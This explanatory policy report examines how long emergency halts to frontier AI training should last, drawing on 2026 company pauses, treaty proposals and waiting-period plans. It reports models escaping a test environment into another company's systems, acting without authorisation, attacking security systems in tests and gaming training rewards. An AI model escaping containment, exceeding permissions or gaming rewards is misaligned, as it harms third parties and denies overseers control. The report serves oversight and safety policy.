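# How long an emergency halt to frontier AI training should last

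## What an emergency training halt is and what its length must cover

An emergency halt to AI training is an order, or a company's own commitment, to temporarily stop training some or all of the most capable AI models while someone assesses a danger. The trigger might be a test result suggesting that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computer networks, or signs that a model is behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Unlike a ban, a halt has an end, and whoever orders it usually has to choose that end before knowing how serious the danger is. A halt that ends too early lets training resume before investigators have an answer, while one that runs too long leaves expensive chips idle and lets developers it doesn't cover gain on those that stopped.

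### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models yet built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI risk, describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of data. During the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

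Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and a scoring system rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. According to the same review, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. An order that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a stage that has produced much of the recent progress.

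Throughout a training run, engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. A halted run can resume from the latest checkpoint, so the developer loses only time and a little recent work. Testers can also examine a checkpoint during the halt.

The most important tests here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something gravely harmful, such as help build a biological weapon. Their results can be inconclusive. For example, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. A halt will often start from this sort of doubt, and its first purpose is then to resolve it.

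### What a halt can stop

The narrowest halt stops a single training run. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) starts with this case. Under its proposal, when a model fails its dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, delays any runs already scheduled for it, and holds back its deployment. The developer also stops work on similar models, since the same capability might appear in them. Other developers do the same once notified. Alaga and Schuett leave open what makes two models "similar", which could depend on architecture, size, training data or computing power, and the definition determines whether the halt covers one project or most of the industry.

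A halt can also cover all of one developer's training runs or only certain types. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the worrying results from Astra, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company put its largest planned RL run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI later restarted the large run but kept holding back some smaller experimental ones, so parts of the halt ended on different dates.

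Treaty proposals mostly apply to all training runs above a compute threshold. Compute means processing power, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². Its drafters would have preferred to base the limit on a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas compute can be counted in advance. The strict limits that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects from four proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the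 art in August 2025, so it would catch many runs that nobody had found dangerous.

Finally, a halt can block only new training runs. Anthropic did this voluntarily in late 2026 when it postponed pretraining its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that the company's research and development continued during the postponement. This kind of halt is the easiest to accept because it interrupts no work in progress, but it is the wrong choice when the worry is about a model already in training.

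None of these halts needs to affect models already in use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that companies under an international agreement could keep serving existing models after they stop frontier research. Whether that is safe depends on how dangerous the existing models are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference (the running of a finished model), and note that rules about training do little once a dangerous system exists. They treat emergency shutdown, such as switching off a data centre where an AI system has escaped control, as a separate problem with its own tools.

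A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. Unlike a halt, it allows training to continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours waiting periods but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### Who could give the order

No international body can order any of this. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) confine the panel's yearly report to findings that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, says that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them. Chatham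 House, the British foreign-policy institute, takes much the same view of international institutions in general, concluding that most lack the means to constrain the leading AI states or the companies.

National power to halt training is also limited. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei wants legislation that would let the US government block frontier training that poses an unacceptable risk, but this is still a proposal. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies' own decisions, and each company could end its halt when it liked.

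### Initial period, renewal period and sunset

In a hypothetical case of a compulsory halt, a developer tells a national agency on 1 March that a checkpoint has given alarming answers in a test about making pathogens. The agency orders the developer to stop that run for 30 days. This is the initial period, the time before anyone must decide whether to extend the halt. The order has a sunset of 31 March, the date it ends unless the agency renews it. On 30 March the agency still has no decision ready, so it adds a renewal period of 15 days, which moves the sunset to 15 April.

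Had the agency done nothing, the developer could have resumed training on 31 March. Under a sunset, then, whoever wants the halt to continue has to act. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has the opposite default, keeping training stopped until the model meets certain safety thresholds, however long that takes. A fact or finding that loosens or ends a restriction in this way is a relaxation condition. An order can combine a sunset with a relaxation condition, for instance by letting the agency lift the halt early if tests find no problems. A long initial period is then less burdensome than it seems, because it is only a maximum.

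### The basic timing condition

For a halt whose purpose is to find something out, the initial period has to be long enough for the finding out. Let W be the length of the window, A the time investigators need to gain access, E the time they need to test or investigate, and D the time the authority needs to decide what to do with the result. The window does its job only if

W ≥ A + E + D.

In the invented case the agency had allowed 6 days for access, 18 for testing and 5 for the decision, which makes 29 and fits into 30. Then the developer and the testers argued over security rules and access took 10 days. The total rose to 33, and the sunset arrived three days before the decision. (The figures are there for the arithmetic only.)

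For access, investigators need the right checkpoint, chips to run it on, and an arrangement that protects the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name two of the difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: proving that the model being tested is the real one, and keeping the process secure for both sides. A company that already has outside evaluators on its premises, as Anthropic now does, can bring A close to zero. Between rival states, A may have no upper limit. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

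E depends on the question, since running a prepared set of tests and explaining why a model failed them take different amounts of time. Investigators need to run the model in either case, so an order that switched off every chip would stop the investigation along with the training. Alaga and Schuett would have developers use the pause to make the model safer as well as to analyse it, but E excludes repair because nobody can promise in advance when it will succeed. In a window built on A + E + D, the authority can find out whether there is a problem, but the problem may still be unfixed when the window ends.

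D is easy to forget. Amodei wants decisions to block training to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials do not act arbitrarily or in secret, and such a process takes time. Lifland also supports the power to block training but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is still weak. An inconclusive test result probably lengthens D, since officials then have to argue about how much weight to give the uncertainty.

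The sum A + E + D assumes that each step starts only when the previous one ends. Some steps overlap, as Alaga and Schuett observe of their own scheme, where analysis can start as soon as a worrying result appears. Where the overlap is large, the sum overstates the time needed. But nobody knows the three times beforehand, and a window set at the median total will be too short half the time. Delays may also occur together, because a developer who resists access is likely to be slow with documents and explanations.

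### Three other clocks

The timing condition concerns only the investigation. How long a halt should last also depends on the length of a training run, the time verification takes, and the cost of each idle day.

A halt of the same length can seriously restrain one developer and not affect another, depending on whether it covers runs in progress and how long those runs last. Stopping a run in progress delays the finished model by roughly the length of the halt, plus the time it takes to restart. A halt only on new starts delays developers who were about to begin a run, but may not affect a developer in mid-run unless it outlasts that run.

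Verification time has three meanings, and people who disagree about halts are sometimes using different ones. One is the time needed to build monitoring, which includes tracking chips, equipping data centres and writing the rules for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods still need research and development before anyone could use them. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, but they say that chips that securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Governments could build the monitoring before any emergency. If they wait until one begins, the halt may end before the monitoring works.

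The length of an emergency halt can also mean the time needed to confirm that the halt has begun. Inspectors would visit known data centres, count the chips and check what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection could start immediately if the host country allowed it. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is for a data centre to account for its chips' hours and show that too few are left over for a forbidden training run.

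The third meaning is the time needed to detect a breach, from when someone secretly resumes training to when others find out. Spreading a run over many small sites slows detection, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes monitoring even small clusters of chips if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model. Detection must also come early enough for others to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause, and finds that as computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner. This shortens the response window, the time its rival has to respond before the secret advance becomes decisive.

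The cost per idle day depends on the scope of the order. A developer who has to stop one run can often move the chips to other work, and Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers plan such substitute projects in advance. A halt on all training above a low threshold leaves fewer substitutes, so more of the hardware sits idle.

These clocks imply different lengths. Investigation and confirmation each set a minimum. Idle cost accrues every day from the first, whereas most of the benefit of an investigation comes at the end, with the answer. Cutting a few days from a halt that was just long enough therefore saves a few days' cost but may lose most of the halt's benefit. Detection is a reason to avoid both very short and long halts. A cheat may go unnoticed until after a very short halt has expired, while in a long one the growth of computing power leaves less time to respond once somebody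 notices.

The conflict is sharper for halts with a wider scope, because they need more time and are also more expensive to keep in force. Halting one run requires access to one company and leaves few chips idle. To halt every large run in several countries, governments that distrust each other must confirm compliance at each large data centre and watch for secret ones, while far more hardware sits unused each day.

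## The case for halts of days or weeks

The first evidence of danger in a training run is usually weak, and waiting for better evidence means letting the run continue. An authority can avoid that wait by halting training for only a week or two. It can do so on little more than a suspicion, because a false alarm would delay the developer only briefly. If the suspicion is right, the authority extends the halt, and by then it has stronger evidence to justify doing so. Developers are also more likely to obey an order that won't make them fall behind their rivals.

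Much depends on whether the authority will renew the halt when it should. Suppose it can choose an initial period of S days or a longer one of T days, and each day costs K. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real, there is a probability q that the authority lets the short halt lapse anyway, which leads to harm H. The short period is then the better choice if

(1 − p) × K × (T − S) > p × q × H.

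The left side is the saving on false alarms, and the right side is the expected harm from halts that lapse too soon. In an invented example, a halt costs $10 million a day and lasts either 14 or 90 days, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and the harm would be $100 billion. The left side is then $684 million, so the short halt is better only if q is below about 7%. The case for a short halt therefore depends on dependable renewal as well as weak evidence of danger.

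The inequality assumes that the longer halt runs its full course. An authority that promptly lifted a long halt after a false alarm would save most of the money that a short halt saves. The case for short halts therefore rests partly on a guess that officials are slow to lift restrictions early. But officials who are slow to act may also be slow to renew a short halt, which makes q larger.

The best evidence on short halts comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each stopped some of their own training in the summer of 2026.

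### OpenAI's two-week pause

According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. During that time, its engineers strengthened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring.

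Separately, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

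This episode seems to support acting on thin evidence. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The suspicion of 7 August was correct, and confirming it took at most 25 days. A company that had waited for confirmation would have spent most of August training a dangerous model under weaker controls.

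OpenAI now uses similar reasoning on a scale of minutes. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI resumed work in stages. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. That is a sensible order for any halt meant to answer a question, because safety and alignment work helps show whether the rest can safely restart.

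OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned RL run, and kept the run on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say that any particular test result prompted the restart, but it published some encouraging results four days later. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These results are for Astra as it was then, while the larger runs OpenAI had held back were meant for future versions. The results are relevant evidence about the next model, but they can't show how it will behave after more training.

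The pause was costly for OpenAI, which reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting the new standards. Part of the expense continues after training restarts, because the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Most of the expense is for better safeguards, which OpenAI would have needed eventually anyway. Still, a short halt can cost a developer much more than the value of the lost days if it has to rebuild its systems before resuming.

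### Anthropic's pauses and its postponed run

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which the company and the UK AI Security Institute reported in late July and early August. In response, Anthropic paused the higher-risk RL environments of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An RL environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with. Anthropic used the time to build a detector for attempts to probe or escape an environment. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the detector.

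Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. This was reasonable because the evaluations had caused the incidents, but during the suspension the company could not use one of its main tools for finding out how dangerous the models were.

Outsiders could not follow this pause as it happened. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to reveal a pause. Given its length, Anthropic's pause was probably under way when the company described its guardrails to Axios. A self-imposed halt may be easy for a company to obey, but it is also easy to keep quiet about or exaggerate.

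Two earlier episodes at Anthropic suggest how much a short interruption can achieve. In February the company noticed that a model in RL training was gaming its rewards instead of doing its tasks properly. One sign was that it had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Engineers discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and carried on. Conditions favoured a short interruption, because the company had caught the fault early and had a clean checkpoint to return to.

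The second episode took longer. By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to those in production for roughly a month. It rebuilt the review process and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments, which it reinstated only after repairing them. Some flawed environments still went undetected. The freeze stopped changes rather than all training, so it was not a full halt, but it gives a rough idea of how long a careful overhaul takes at a company that wants one and has complete access to its own systems.

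Anthropic's most recent delay is a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to a passage from Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Of all the company halts, this one comes closest to a short initial period with the option of renewal, and Anthropic itself decides whether to renew.

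Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though one day's price movement can have many causes. On LessWrong, the forum where StanislavKrym posted the passage, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, somebody inside would probably expose it. The first commenter's suspicion is hard to rule out from public information, and if it is correct, the delay did little to hurt or restrain Anthropic. Lifland, whose group models AI progress, expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only days.

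Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future ones, according to the terms Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the rule as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer.

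Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He argues that if six more generations of models separate the present from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waiting periods would delay that AI by only 84 days, and that generously assumes nothing else advances while the company waits. This is a strong objection to waiting periods as a way of gaining time, but a weaker one to a short halt meant to give people time to answer a specific question, because the value of that halt depends on the answer and what people do with it.

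The waiting period does support the claim that short restrictions are easier to accept. Amodei wants a law to set it initially at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, but Anthropic, acting alone, has committed to 14. Anthropic's record on pausing training also supports the claim. The company had made an open-ended pledge to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, it backed away from that pledge in February, on the grounds that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue. Yet it carried out several limited pauses within the same year.

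### A shutdown order with no end date

The companies chose the lengths of all these halts themselves. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. This restricted the sale of finished models but not training.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, is a bill that would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

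The bill includes no expiry date or renewal procedure for such an order, and no finding would automatically lift it, so it would presumably stand until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. The company would have to act to end the halt, whereas an expiry date would require the government to act to extend it.

The bill provides for review. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order would remain in force. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and the request would fail if no answer came. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. The five-day limit is weak evidence of how quickly the bill's drafters think officials can decide in an emergency, because an official who did nothing for five days would have complied.

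The power is also poorly suited to halting training. The bill does not list a halt to training among the actions the Secretary can order, although the Secretary could order other proportionate steps. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing at least ten deaths, and the bill excludes anything that occurs in structured testing. OpenAI's finding about Astra came from tests, so it could not have triggered an order. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because it began in a test and ended on another company's systems. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which may leave out a model that is still in training and not yet on sale.

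None of this is law yet. The official U.S. House of Representatives record lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Whether two weeks were enough

In two weeks, OpenAI hardened its training environments to a standard it found acceptable for some of its RL work, but not for the run that worried it most. The hold on its largest run lasted 21 days counting from the Astra announcement, or 38 from the disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not said exactly when the hold began. Anthropic similarly resumed most RL training after several weeks, with some of the riskiest environments still stopped.

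A supporter of short halts could reasonably reply that this is how the method should work. The halt begins broad, the easy cases resume soon, and the hard ones stay stopped for longer. But OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold after the second week because of a relaxation condition, which required it to wait until new requirements were in place. If a government had ordered a two-week halt with a strict sunset, OpenAI could have restarted the run on day 15 unless officials had already prepared a renewal. The company's experience therefore supports a short first review more than it supports a short halt.

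It is also unclear whether anyone chose two weeks in advance. OpenAI first reported the figure after the pause ended, so it may just be how long the engineering took. A deadline works differently, because the people under investigation know when it will expire and can delay until then.

When Anthropic reported that most of its RL training had resumed, its own analysis of the incidents was unfinished, and an independent review by the evaluation group METR was still being planned. The new detector may well have made it safe to resume, but the company did so before it fully understood why its models had behaved as they did. An emergency halt is supposed to give people time to find that out.

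Both companies also judged their own cases. OpenAI decided what counted as critical, designed the safeguards and then ruled that they were good enough, while every extra week delayed its own product, which is a reason to suspect that the pauses were too short. But the companies could also move faster than any government, because their engineers already had the checkpoints, chips and logs, and their executives could decide within a day. An outside agency would need extra time to get access and make decisions, so the two weeks that were barely enough for OpenAI's own staff would probably be too short for the agency.

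## The case for halts of two to six months

In two or three months, an outside agency could get access to a checkpoint, bring in independent testers, let the developer attempt a repair, and have the testers check whether the repair worked. Officials could then use the results to decide whether training could resume. Companies and governments are also more likely to tolerate a halt that stays under six months.

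METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how long a round of outside testing takes. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access four weeks before the model's release and spent three weeks evaluating it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR was testing a model that OpenAI was about to release, so an emergency investigation of an unfinished model would probably take at least as long.

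The basic timing condition, W ≥ A + E + D, leaves out repair, but an authority can add a fixed time R for an attempt, followed by a second round of testing:

W ≥ A + E₁ + R + E₂ + D.

Suppose access takes 10 days, each round of testing 28, each repair 21 and the decision 7. Only the 28-day figure comes from experience. A halt with one round of testing and no repair would last 45 days. A repair and retest would add 49 days, bringing the total to 94. If the first repair fails, a second repair and retest would bring it to 143 days, and a third would bring it to 192, slightly more than six months.

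A medium halt also gives officials fewer chances to let it lapse by mistake. If an investigation needs 98 days and each halt period lasts 14, the authority has to renew the halt six times. With a 5% chance of wrongly failing to renew each time, the halt has roughly a one in four chance of ending too soon. A single 98-day period avoids all six decisions. In practice, the lapses wouldn't be independent, because officials who have renewed a halt twice have the paperwork ready but may also be losing patience.

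### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the best-known request for a halt of this length in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute was responding to the race between the labs, not to a failed test of a particular model, so it wanted all of them to stop at once.

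Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it mainly hoped the companies would stop racing and use the time to work out together how to proceed more safely. It also wanted oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power. It suggested a compute threshold as one way to decide which training runs the pause would cover, since "more powerful than GPT-4" has no exact meaning before a model exists.

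The institute conceded that all this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and defended the pause as a way to channel political will. It also argued that rivals could not catch up in six months. That is a reason to avoid a much longer pause, but it doesn't show that six months would achieve anything in particular.

The argument about rivals is also weaker now. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes Amodei's November essay, in which he estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-month halt in the United States alone could use up at least half of that lead. An authority relying on the institute's reasoning today would need a shorter halt or one that also covered China.

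The institute was inconsistent about whether six months was a minimum. The letter asked for "at least" six months, but the FAQs described the request as a pause "for 6 months". If six months was only a minimum, somebody would have to decide when to end the pause.

The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had failed to secure a pause, despite more than 30,000 signatories. Max Tegmark, the institute co-founder who had organised it, said he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The institute had hoped that a public commitment by all labs would relieve this pressure, but no lab could count on the others to make one. The number of signatures shows that a six-month pause could attract wide support, but signing was much easier than stopping a training run.

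Nobody paused, so the episode can't show what labs would have done with the time, but it tells us more about governments, which had the same six months either way. The Future of Life Institute reported in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. That is quick for legislation, but the EU's law was still a draft. A real pause might have made lawmakers hurry, or it might have removed the urgency. Either way, six months looks too short to create a system of regulation, even if it is ample for testing a model.

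### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett published their scheme as the institute's six months ran out. In it, a pause starts when a model fails its dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers would stop work on that model and similar ones. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so that nobody could quickly reproduce the capability.

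Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as failing. They think the bar for failing should be very high because a pause is intrusive, but if it is too high, dangerous models will pass. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That principle doesn't settle which capabilities are dangerous enough or how long the pause should last.

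During the pause, the developer would first contain the model, for example by cutting it off from outside networks, and guard it against theft. The developer would then find out why the model failed, try to make it safer, and add controls on how people could use it. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that studying a model's inner workings took too long to be practical during a pause. If so, the developer would have to explain the failure mostly by running further tests of the model's behaviour.

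Work resumes when the developer understands the dangerous capability well enough and has adequate precautions in place, and when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so the model may have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. E₂ would then be longer than E₁, and the 28 days allowed for retesting in the example above would be optimistic. They also expect that deciding whether to resume will involve uncertainty and some discretion, which adds to D.

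The length of the pause also depends on who decides it. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself, and public pressure influences how long it waits. Developers could instead sign a contract and decide together, but this might break antitrust law, and a company could still pay the penalty and keep training. A law could leave the decision to a regulator, who would act on an auditor's recommendation.

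Alaga and Schuett find another arrangement particularly promising, in which all developers hire the same auditor. The auditor would test their models, tell the other developers when a model failed, and decide when each developer could resume. This would save a lot of time in an emergency, because the auditor would already have access and know the models. A halt of two or three months might then be enough to repair and retest a model. An agency that first had to negotiate access would need longer.

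The pause could end sooner for some developers than for others. Those who stopped only because they had a similar model will want to restart first, and tests may quickly show that their models lack the dangerous capability. A developer who has fallen behind has reason to want a longer pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that when there are several auditors, such a company might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Reviewing each developer's case by a fixed date would limit how much it could gain this way.

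The scheme supports a halt of two to six months only indirectly, because it sets no end date. The work it lists could plausibly take that long, but the model could stay stopped for years if attempts to repair it keep failing.

### Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days restricts only how a company uses a significantly more capable model after training it, so it is not a training halt. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

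The purpose of the waiting period is to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. Häggström quotes a passage in which Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies already use models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes.

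Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue during the wait with the company's previous, only slightly weaker model. They therefore calculate a delay of about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

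Amodei's "perhaps" suggests that 60 to 90 days is a starting point, not a precise estimate. Proposals for similar rules vary widely. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on LessWrong, annawang (2026) suggested starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. She also quoted an idea from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, that only models trained at least nine months earlier should assist AI research. Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants a longer period.

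annawang argues for lengthening the wait because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal. Some may appear only when many copies of a model work together, when it works on a very long task, or when it remembers earlier work. This is also a good argument for longer halts, because if a fault appears only after a model has worked on something for several weeks, hiring more testers won't reveal it in a few days.

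In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment. An agency could hardly do the same in an emergency, because it would have to release a model it suspected of being dangerous.

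*Beware delaying public deployment* warns of the reverse arrangement, in which a company delays a model's public release while still developing and using it internally. At the time, Anthropic had voluntarily kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. Companies can evidently tolerate a delay of that length if they can keep working during it.

### What the waiting period can teach about halts

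A halt and a waiting period both give testers time before a company takes its next step. If 60 to 90 days is enough to examine a finished model thoroughly, it is a reasonable first guess for the testing time in a halt. It is only a guess because Amodei proposed the period to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development, not to fit a particular set of tests.

The length of a waiting period is a poor guide to how long a halt developers would accept. During a waiting period, developers can keep using their chips, and in Anthropic's 14-day version the company can still use the new model for safety and security work. They can also plan for the wait months ahead. An emergency halt comes with little warning and stops the training itself, so a company that accepted a 90-day wait might well oppose a 90-day halt. However, waiting periods recur with every significant advance, while emergency halts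 should be rare. Developers might tolerate a longer interruption if they expected it only once in several years.

The wait in annawang's rule doesn't block further training, because that would give developers an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would let improved algorithms accumulate, ready for use as soon as the wait ended. Emergency halts also discourage testing. A developer who could lose three months over one alarming result has a reason not to look for one, and the longer the halt, the stronger the reason. Medium halts therefore need compulsory testing on a schedule that the developer doesn't control. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out mandatory tests, which would meet part of this need.

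The part of Amodei's plan most like an emergency halt has no set length. It would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The block would presumably end once those improvements were in place, much as a pause would under Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

Political support for even the waiting period is uncertain. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) made Amodei's general case for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. The heads of several rival companies endorsed it within hours, according to Parekh, although Nvidia's chief executive dissented and Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November essay, which added the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and other specific rules, met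 a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". If companies and politicians resist a rule that lets training continue, they would probably resist a compulsory halt of the same length more strongly, at least until an obvious emergency changed their minds.

### Why choose a round number in advance?

Six months and 90 days are round numbers that may not have been based on the work a halt is meant to allow. There is no reason to expect that testing whether a model can break into a browser will take as long as explaining why it deceived its testers. A halt that is longer than necessary wastes money, and the investigators may let the work expand to fill it. A halt that is too short may be worse, because people can mistake its expiry for a finding that the model is safe. The six-month letter was especially open to this objection, since the institute admitted that the work it had in mind would take longer.

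The reply is that a length chosen in advance is only a default. When an authority orders a halt, it doesn't yet know how hard the investigation will be, and without a default it would have to negotiate the length with an angry developer during an emergency. With a default, everyone knows when the first decision is due. The authority can lift the halt early if the alarm was false and extend it if the work is unfinished. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the waiting period but mentions no power to shorten it.

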